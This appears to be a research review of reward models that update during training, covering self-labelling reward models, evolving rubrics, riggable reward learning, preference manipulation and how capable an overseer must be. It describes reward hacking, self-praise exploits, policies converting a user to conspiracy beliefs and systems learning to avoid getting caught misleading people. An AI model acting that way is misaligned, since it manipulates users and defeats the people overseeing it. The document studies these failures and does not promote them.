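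Checking against known answers doesn't ensure sound reasoning either. In another experiment, the policy saw the true answer during training and a random answer at test time. Models rewarded for correctness learned to justify whatever answer they saw, whether the reward came from labels or from the evaluator. When the evaluator instead judged whether the solution followed logically, the policy mostly stopped copying the answer it saw and scored over 80%.

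### Reward models that write their own labels

Some methods take a reward model already trained on preferences and keep updating it without new preference data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one called R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a reply. Huang and colleagues found that these numbers are more similar for two replies that people rated the same way than for two they rated differently.

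At each training step, R2M takes several replies to the same prompt and labels the one the reward model scores highest as better and the one it scores lowest as worse. It then trains the reward model on this pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term pushes some replies' scores away from the rest of their group. This term standardises the scores first, so a group whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 1.

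Self-supplied labels can't reverse a mistaken ranking. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering reply 0.5 points above an honest one, which means it predicts that 62% of people would prefer the flattering reply. If only 30% do, fresh human votes would reverse the order. A self-supplied label counts as a unanimous vote for flattery and widens the gap. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many prompts. Wilson and colleagues' reasoning makes this plausible for unrelated errors, but a general bias toward flattery would cause related errors across prompts.

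The table compares R2M with a frozen reward model and with a version that retrained only the scoring layer on its own labels, without using hidden states. The chat results are length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The summaries came from a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
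| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling alone helped slightly in one task and clearly hurt the other. The hidden states seem to supply real information, since replacing them with random noise cut the chat result to 25.4%. They could also become a new weakness, because they belong to the policy and training might change them in ways that raise the score without improving the text.

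R2M stays stable mostly by limiting what can change. It freezes the reward model's language-model part and updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads hidden states. It also gives the original representation of each reply a minimum weight in the score. These measures don't check the new scores against people's judgments, and no rule limits how far the scoring layer can move over a long run.

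*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) describes SAVE, a method that doesn't need hidden states. Its reward model has a second output, which predicts the average score of the policy's replies to a prompt. SAVE treats replies that score above this prediction as good examples and those below it as bad ones. Early in training, it discards replies that score close to the prediction, but it narrows this excluded range until it uses every reply.

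The paper calls the predicted average a "value anchor", but it is the reward model's estimate of its own scores and isn't tied to anything outside the model. If all scores rise by ten points, the anchor rises with them. If the flattering reply scores 2 and the honest one scores 1, the average is 1.5 and the flattering reply becomes the good example.

SAVE still raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored replies, much as R2M does, gave at most 76.1%. Using each group's actual average score instead of the predicted one cut accuracy to about 69%, so the method depends on details that look minor.

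Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of exploitability, as the fixed reward model in the Cooper experiment showed. Better evidence for SAVE is that a fresh policy trained on its finished reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, as judged by an AI model, against 30.2% with the original reward model. The authors acknowledge that human judgments would be stronger evidence and that they tested only small models. The preference training SAVE started from probably kept its reward model from drifting. A short run can end before the effect of that training wears off, but the paper gives no reason to expect the effect to last through a run ten times as long.

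### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, that a judge model uses to score a reply. People can read rubrics, so changes to them are easier to inspect than changes to a neural network. Models can write useful rubrics for themselves. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model improved steadily when its only reward was how well its reasoning scored on rubrics it had proposed. When the scores were random, it didn't improve, and its performance dropped suddenly after about 200 steps.

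A fixed rubric tends to stop distinguishing between replies as the policy learns to satisfy it. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen even when a model alternated between training its replies and its rubrics on a fixed schedule. The share of prompts with eight identically scored replies rose from 29% after 800 steps to 44% after 1,000.

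The RACE method updates the rubrics when the scores stop being informative. One 8-billion-parameter model writes both replies and rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model scores the replies. When the scores for a prompt are nearly identical, RACE skips the prompt if the replies are nearly identical too. If the replies differ, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scored replies for later. Rubric training begins when enough prompts have scores that are both high and nearly equal, and it ends when the rubrics stop improving.

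RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed timetable. Its rubrics also helped both the small judge and GPT-5.4 pick the better reply more often. About a quarter of prompts still had identical scores, but that share didn't keep growing.

The trigger detects only a loss of information. If flattering replies score 0.9 and honest ones 0.2, the scores are well spread, so RACE does not act. Rubric training can also preserve mistakes, because a new rubric earns a positive reward for ordering the saved pair as the old rubric did and a negative reward for reversing that order. If the old scores were exactly tied, a fixed rule chose the order, so the new rubric is trained to match an arbitrary choice.

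RACE also adjusts its thresholds to keep the share of skipped prompts near a target. If rubrics began to fail on most prompts, the adjustment would make the definition of failure stricter, so fewer prompts would count as failures. Adjustable thresholds did slightly better than fixed ones in the experiments (73.0 against 72.1), but a developer who wants to be warned of widespread rubric failure should still keep one threshold fixed.

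*EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) lets more of the reward function change. It can revise the criteria, how a judge turns them into scores, and how several scores combine. Every five training steps, an AI designer reads recent replies and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several repairs. EvoRS then replays recent cases under the current reward system and under each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if it fixes the targeted cases while leaving good cases and useful distinctions intact.

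The researchers tested EvoRS with a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and roleplay. Three AI judges rated the quality of the replies, and a separate audit counted those that showed known patterns of reward hacking. The researchers set the audit's categories before comparing methods, hid them from the designer and applied them without knowing which method had produced each reply.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing, hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay, hacking |
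|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Rubric that gains new criteria | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics built from pairs of replies | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

All the other methods increased hacking, and in roleplay all of them made the policy worse than it was before training. EvoRS's result is more convincing because the audit was hidden from the designer, who couldn't adjust the reward to suit its categories. But the audit only counts kinds of hacking that the researchers had thought of.

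Two further tests bear on drift. When the researchers trained a new policy using the final reward system from an earlier EvoRS run, unchanged throughout, roleplay quality was only 60.6. So the benefit came from changing the reward as the policy changed, and the final reward system was a poor one for a policy at the start of training. Removing the option to reject all proposals lowered roleplay quality from 65.7 to 63.9. In practice, the replay test is a bounded modifier because it lets the reward function change freely in form but requires evidence for every step.

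### Judges with outside lessons

A judge can also learn from outside information on some tasks and apply what it has learned to others. Moonshot AI took this approach with its Kimi K2 model in 2025. The model acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its replies to open-ended prompts against written rubrics. During training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts at tasks where a program can check success. This is meant to improve the critic's judgment on open-ended prompts too. It may help with skills such as spotting a faulty argument, but software test results provide little evidence about how to judge whether a consoling message is sincere.

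*URPO* (2025) also trains on preference data. One model serves as both "player" and "referee", and each training batch contains three kinds of task. On questions with known answers, a rule scores the player's answers. On open-ended prompts, the model scores its own replies as referee. On sets of replies that already have a ranking, the referee scores each reply and is rewarded by Kendall's τ, which measures how well its ranking agrees with the given one. Four replies form six pairs, so a referee that orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly gets a reward of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

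The ranked data are the only part of the batch that directly teaches the model to judge open-ended replies. Without them, the referee could drift towards giving every reply full marks, which would benefit the player. A referee that scores all the ranked replies equally puts no pair in the right order, so it receives no reward under the basic formula. The questions with known answers can't replace the ranked data, because the model acts only as the player on them. This is a good reason to keep some human preferences in such a loop, although the replies in a fixed set of rankings will gradually become less like those the policy produces.

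### What makes an anchor work

An anchor has to cover the behaviour that could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies before and after training on rubrics. Strong judges that followed the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while strong judges without rubrics preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether a reply contains something, such as all the requested points. Checking those criteria more accurately doesn't help if the rubric leaves out the faults that matter. Similarly, known answers in mathematics don't help when the policy is learning to write essays.

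The anchor needs to be independent in two ways: the policy mustn't be able to change it, and its mistakes mustn't coincide with those of the rest of the reward function. The stored votes of Shafayat and colleagues met the first condition even though they came from the same model, but SAVE's predicted average does not. RLME's three frozen evaluators met the first condition but not the second, because they all overrated confident phrasing. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that an AI judge inherits the blind spots of the model behind it, so adding judges trained on similar text may add little independence. A program that compares numbers has different blind spots from a language model, which is probably why a few known answers helped RLME more than three extra evaluators did.

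The share of anchored data is the hardest to set. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions. An AI judge scored the predictions from 5 to 25, and a program scored some of them as either 0 or 25. The Qwen team mixed nine parts judge scores with one part program scores. The model still learned to praise itself in its predictions, for example by remarking that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team credits the programmed checks with countering this, but it also tightened the judge's criteria and the rules for extracting the prediction, so the 10% share may not have been enough alone.

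By the earlier formula, giving programmed checks a 10% share of the reward wouldn't have been enough to deter a strong exploit. A response that fails a check loses at most 25 points on that part of the reward. If self-praise adds five points to the judge's score, failing the check lowers the total reward only when checks make up more than 5/30, or 17%, of it. At 10%, the checks can deter only exploits that add less than about 2.8 points to the judge's score.

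RLME needed a smaller share partly because its reward had a ceiling. A probability can't exceed 100%, so where an honest solution already gets 90%, no exploit can gain more than 0.105. An ordinary reward model has no such ceiling, and a more capable policy may find exploits that gain more. If the best exploit gains ten points and a failed check subtracts 25, the checks must cover 29% of the data. Capping the possible gain at one point reduces that to 4%. A developer who can run only a few outside checks should also cap the part of the reward that the model supplies.

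## Keeping the policy from steering its own reward

A policy that talks to people can influence a reward function that learns from their judgments, because it can change what they want or say they want. If training also credits the policy with the rewards that follow, it reinforces steering people towards judgments that are easy to satisfy.

### When learning becomes choosing

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it. Their example is a child who doesn't know whether to value becoming a banker or becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and permanently adopts the answer. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

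Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes beforehand about the parents' answers.

| Prior belief | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
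| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% banker | 0% banker | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and asking the mother gives a reward of 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing new from the answer.

A process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, and let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given h. The condition is that for every action a,

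e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) e(h, a, o)

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. In words, the current average must equal the expected average after the next observation, whatever the policy does. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The policy can still decide how much to learn. A child with either of the first two priors can replace a half-and-half mixture with certainty by asking, but can't make one answer more likely.

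An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In an uninfluenceable process, the policy's observations serve only as evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin-flip prior shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In one possible family, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banker is right, so banker must be right in every family where she would say it, including this one. By the same argument, doctor must be right in this family because the father would say it, but no fact about the family can make both answers right.

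Besides favouring the easy option, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower under every possible reward function. Suppose that asking the mother loses one point under both reward functions, and the child knows she will say banker and the father doctor. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 points instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal policy never accepts such a certain loss under an unriggable process, whereas for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes an optimal policy accept one.

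### What the conditions leave open

An unriggable learning process can still reward the opposite of what was intended. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap. Similarly, a reward model's average preference between blunt and gentle replies could stay the same while it learns to reward blunt replies to users who wanted gentle ones, and vice versa.

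Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The counterpart may need strange reward functions. In the example of the coin-flip parents, it uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker", and half of each reward when they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these two cases apart, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly the banker reward.

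The counterpart has the same optimal behaviour, so the theorem implies that some uninfluenceable process also makes the chess agent lose on purpose. The stricter condition guarantees that the reward depends on facts about the environment, but not that anyone cares about those facts.

A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, raises a further problem. Suppose the reward function is permanently set to how much the human teacher smiles. The agent can't change this rule, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still earn more reward by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Unriggability stops the agent from manipulating the rule that scores behaviour, but not the people whose reactions the rule scores. Any fixed reward function meets the condition, however exploitable it is.

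The post gives an example of how a sensible-looking procedure can fail. An AI system has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If it first works out which guard is truthful and commits to that guard's answer only when certain, it can delay becoming certain or take control of the guard. Committing at once to a randomly chosen guard's answer is proper learning in the formal sense, even though that guard may be the liar.

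The post also warns that combining Bayesian updating with function approximation may break the condition. Neural reward models are function approximators, so developers can't assume that theirs meet it. They could test this directly by having two policies gather comparisons, training several reward models on each set, and measuring the score gaps on one fixed collection of replies. If the average gaps differ between the two sets by more than chance, the choice of policy has changed what the reward model learns.

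### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have learned under that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on.

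The experiment used a small grid. Money lay just north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money was worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step subtracted 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent kept an equal mixture of the two rewards. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table shows the reward of the best policy in each case.

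| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by the reward it learned | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent, by the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes steps walking to the mother for an answer it can already predict. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids them, because an answer from either would commit it to the reward function that yields less. Instead, it takes the money while its reward is still a mixture. When the parents' answers are coin flips, it asks the father because he is closer, and acts on the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree.

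The counterfactual agent does well partly because the correct answer is defined as the one the default policy leads to, which is the mother's. If the father gave better advice, the same method would reliably learn the wrong reward. The agents also knew the relevant probabilities, whereas a real system would have to estimate what people would have said without it. Developers of language models could approximate the counterfactual by collecting comparisons from people who don't use the system, but such people become harder to find as its use spreads.

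The remedy also takes away much of the flexibility that makes updates useful. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much in advance. Even in the toy example, they would need exact definitions of "asking" and "parent". The paper leaves open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

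### When preferences really change

The counterfactual remedy treats people's answers before the system arrived as the right ones, even though people sometimes change their minds for the better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that people construct many of their preferences while choosing, and that the wording of a question can affect the answer. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to judge in the way a preference model assumes, which changed the preferences they expressed and led to better-aligned reward functions. A policy that controls what raters read can also influence the preferences they express, but it isn't trained to make the reward function better aligned.

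Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal description of such situations, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of actions
- a set of cognitive states θ that a person can be in
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.

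An ordinary decision process has one reward function. In this model, each version of the person may score the same event differently, and it does not specify which version's score should count.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which keeps or makes him a sceptic. Bob the believer and Bob the sceptic score these actions as follows.

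| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic, and the reward at each step depends on his preferences at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, which totals 100H − 200. Over two steps, showing the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy converts Bob even though he initially objects.

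Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for the case where there are two reward functions, outcomes are deterministic and the change in preferences is irreversible. If influencing preferences makes a higher long-run average reward possible, doing so becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. Recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

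Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and converts him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Fresh feedback is a poor safeguard when the policy controls the state of mind of the person giving it. Retraining the reward model may not free Bob, because as a believer he will repeat that he wants more of the same.

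Rewarding a system for satisfying a person's initial preferences can also cause the influence this approach seems to rule out. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet who hates being one, and keeps him a poet because his earlier self would have approved.

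### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences count.

| Objective | How it scores behaviour | Best policy for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences held then | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Converts him, even over one step | Ignores earlier objections |
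| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Keeps him as he began | Locks preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences people would have had without the system | Does nothing | Gives up improvements that the system could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only for policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Does nothing | May allow almost no useful action |
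| Myopic reward | The current step only, by current preferences | Keeps him as he is | Limits capability and still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | By one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Picks an efficient policy among those that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Does nothing | Often allows only inaction |

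The natural shifts objective resembles the counterfactual remedy and has the same weakness, since the preferences people would have had without the system may be bad. It would also have the system help the unhappy poet become a poet, because he would have kept that ambition without the system. Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF for language models as similar to the final and myopic objectives. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so it may already have flattered or misled them.

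The same table of scores can describe a case where influence seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who is scrolling on her phone, and replace the conspiracy theories with nudges to exercise. Diana resents the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she feels energetic. Many people would want the system to nudge her, but her scores are identical to Bob's. Since no formula that uses only these scores can give different results for the two cases, a person has to decide which influence is legitimate.

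Real-time reward can override even unanimous preferences. In another example, the person's first version gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the influenced version gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but ten steps of inaction earn 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

The gain comes entirely from the 20 points that the influenced version adds to every score. A reward model has no natural zero, so an update could accidentally inflate all its scores in the same way. Developers can prevent this by shifting each version so that one fixed reference behaviour always scores zero. With inaction as the reference, influence in this example always loses five points and never recovers them. Recentring can't undo a real change in taste, however, and for Bob it makes the problem worse. Converting him then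 loses 110 points and gains 200 per step afterwards, so it produces a net gain after two steps instead of three.

### Whether training rewards steering

These incentives matter only if the training objective credits a policy for rewards it receives after influencing the reward function. Most RLHF scores each reply separately and freezes the reward model while the policy trains, so a reply's reward doesn't depend on how it affects the next reward model. The policy's outputs may still shift later reward models when they're used as comparison data, but training doesn't directly reinforce this effect.

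A short horizon isn't a complete defence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later, so its harm counts only under a longer horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can also reward the policy for getting users addicted, which takes many steps.

A system can also acquire a long horizon indirectly. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction includes the effects of all the later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining such a predictor and following its latest version amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the best long-horizon policy. Rewarding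 long-term user satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update, could bring back some of the same incentive.

### What a speed limit adds

Bob's conversion took one step. Suppose instead that each exposure moves him only a tenth of the way from sceptic to believer, and his scores change in proportion. The first ten exposures then score −100, −80, −60, up to 80, for a total of −100, and every later one scores 100. Constant exposure overtakes doing nothing at 13 steps instead of three, or at 113 steps if each exposure moves him only a hundredth of the way.

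The speed limit therefore delays the payoff without removing it. The initial loss totals 100 points at any of these speeds, although a policy that steers more slowly goes longer without the reward it would get for doing nothing. The delay is useful if it is longer than the policy's horizon, or if an overseer checks often enough to intervene before the influence pays off.

Limiting the total change in Bob's preferences can remove a system's incentive to change them. Showing conspiracy theories scores more than 10 points only once Bob is more than 55% of the way to being a believer. If he could never move past that point, doing nothing would be the best policy at every horizon. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both how fast a system may change preferences and the cumulative change relative to a baseline policy. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that gradually adopts Bob's new tastes,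 and developers can limit the model's updates much more easily than they can limit changes in Bob.

Both limits also hold back legitimate change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people with personal AI assistants in a society where the most useful values shift over time. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and pulls the user towards that model with strength α. At every step, the model closes a fraction λ of its gap to the user's current values, and the user closes a fraction k of their gap to the most useful values.

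If those values drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out social influence and random exploration, the equations settle at

user's lag behind the environment = (v/k) (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and k = α = 0.1, a user without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) raises this lag to 0.12. One that updates slowly (λ = 0.01) raises it to 1.1, because it keeps pulling the user back towards values they once held.

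Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment that doesn't adapt risks locking in values. User satisfaction may not reveal the problem, because in their model people use an assistant more when it matches their values, even if those values no longer suit the environment. They base this conclusion on equations and simulations, and they assume that every environment has a best set of values.

Real influence can also run in the opposite direction to Bob's. In one experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, brief AI-generated dialogues weakened deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A strict limit on influence would also prevent beneficial changes like this.

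### Stopping the updates

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a more drastic limit, stopping some updates altogether. He describes a hypothetical brain-like AI system with a fixed reward function and two learning processes. One learns how the world works. The other shapes the system's desires, meaning its sense of which plans are good, so that they predict reward more and more closely. Too much shaping (over-sculpting) makes the desires also fit the reward function's mistakes, while with too little (under-sculpting) they may never fit what the designers intended.

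Stopping all changes to desires after a set time would probably fail, because the system can learn an unwanted desire before the right one, and then no stopping time gives it the right desire. For example, if people get annoyed whenever they catch the system misleading them, Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading anyone, because the annoyance follows directly from getting caught.

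He finds selective pauses more promising, and thinks human compassion may depend on one. In his simplified account, the brain updates its model of other people's feelings when people are present, and keeps using that model without updating it when they are absent. Most people therefore don't unlearn compassion just because they could harm someone far away without consequences. A reward model could similarly learn only from outputs that people or reliable checks have judged, and stay fixed while it scores everything else. This rule would exclude evaluators that learn from their own labels.

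Stopping early has two main drawbacks. The desires that remain depend on the order of the system's experiences, and perhaps on chance, which makes them harder to predict. Byrnes thinks the greater problem is that concepts such as "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations. Those associations can conflict in an unfamiliar situation, and a system that no longer learns from reward gets no guidance about which of them matter. If a reward function is learned from people, stopping its updates also means scoring by their initial preferences, with the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

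A capable system might also limit its own updates. Byrnes compares this to avoiding cigarettes so you don't get addicted. The grid agent that stayed away from both parents is a simple example. This behaviour preserves good desires as well as bad ones, so whether it helps depends on what the system learned first.

Byrnes distinguishes his idea from the KL penalty, which limits behaviour rather than desires. A system with fixed desires could still act in completely new ways, and he thinks powerful systems will have to. That freedom makes the quality of the fixed desires more important.

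Some replies question whether a good stopping point exists. One commenter notes that a system can suffer from both problems at once, although the terms imply a safe middle. Another argues that models such as Claude already apply moral intuitions from human culture to unfamiliar cases, so their concepts may extend better than Byrnes fears. Byrnes agrees that current language models are basically fine, which he attributes mostly to their imitation of human text. He expects that influence to weaken as training relies more on reinforcement learning.

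## How capable the overseer must be

Every limit on a changing reward function needs an overseer, which may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. How capable the overseer must be depends on its task. A short program can check that a reward has changed by less than 0.1, but judging a long proof can take an expert mathematician.

### The case for near-equal capability

One argument that the overseer must be roughly as capable as the policy comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator makes images and learns from how well a discriminator can tell them from real photographs. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post *Foom & Doom 2* observed that the two networks improve only while they are fairly evenly matched, and that people usually assume the same about a judge and the system it supervises.

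A judge that the policy can nearly always fool gives it little to learn from. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts half of all replies, all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. If it accepts 99%, all eight get the same verdict 92% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts. The same happens if the judge rejects 99% of replies.

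*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that the true reward rises slowly if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies a policy tends to write, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose a policy gives a good reply and a bad one equally often. One reward model always scores the good reply 0.01 points higher. Another scores it a full point higher on 90% of prompts and a full point lower on the other 10%. On average, the second pulls the policy towards good replies 80 times as strongly, although it is less accurate. GRPO's rescaling removes much of this difference. The paper also shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's replies and nearly equal scores to another's.

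By the time a judge accepts almost everything, its signal is weak, but the worse problem is that training has already moved the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The commenter expected a language-model judge to fail this way once the policy could find loopholes that the judge couldn't. They also guessed that a judge trained on human writing could reach at most some multiple of human ability.

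### The brain as a counterexample

The same commenter then raised the human brain as an apparent counterexample. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and starts life knowing nothing useful. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. The commenter asked why the larger learning subsystem doesn't learn to trick the smaller steering subsystem.

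Byrnes objected that neither subsystem is a self-contained agent with goals, so people shouldn't talk as if one supervised the other. If they did, they would have to say that the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat more under certain conditions, and that anyone who takes the weight-loss drug Ozempic thwarts it. The commenter agreed and replaced "supervise" with "act as the critic for", but still wondered how such a small critic could work. One suggestion was that the steering subsystem borrows some of the larger subsystem's capacity by learning to interpret it. Another was that its detectors rarely face deliberate attack. For example, spiders don't try to evade the brain's spider detector, although a prankster with a toy spider might fool it.

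Byrnes's account suggests another explanation, that the steering subsystem doesn't have to evaluate plans. It has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity, and relies on its own simple sensory circuits. In mice, one such circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and makes the animal run. Because these circuits don't process arguments, a more persuasive argument can't fool them. In a reply to another comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes wrote that the parts of the brain's reward function that matter for alignment are not very complicated, and that much of the complexity of human values comes from learning and thinking during life.

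The brain is only weak evidence that a simple overseer can control a capable policy. People exploit their own reward systems, for example with addictive drugs. The brain's reward system also looks successful partly because people judge it by values that it gave them.

Byrnes doesn't conclude that a simple learned judge would be enough for powerful AI. He thinks that RLHF works because it optimises only mildly, and that strong optimisation against a learned reward model finds inputs on which the model fails. He also expects a language-model judge to teach a system to avoid getting caught, for example when it misleads people. A low score for a catastrophic action would also come too late.

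### Four jobs

Overseeing a changing reward function involves at least four jobs, and a more capable policy makes some of them much harder than others.

| Job | What it requires | Effect of a more capable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a numerical cap | Arithmetic, and code that the policy can't alter | None, unless the policy can tamper with the code or the measurements |
| Judging outputs | Telling good work from work that only looks good | The work is harder to follow and its mistakes are better hidden |
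| Noticing a new exploit | Finding a fault that nobody has described yet | There are more exploits to find, and some leave no obvious trace |
| Deciding that the reward function should change | Knowing what people want, and having the authority to act | The consequences are harder to foresee, but people still have to choose |

The steering subsystem does something close to the first job, because it applies fixed rules to simple measurements. Similarly, a program that rejects any reward update above 0.02 nats works equally well for a weak policy and a strong one, although choosing that threshold takes judgment. The discriminator in an adversarial network does the second job, and most of the evidence about capability concerns that job.

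### Oversight across a capability gap

Work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which began in 2023, studied what a weaker supervisor can draw out of a stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how often a weaker overseer succeeds when the stronger model works against it. They had language models play four games in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. An overseer rated d points below its opponent wins with probability

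1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. A deficit of 400 Elo points gives the overseer a 9% chance.

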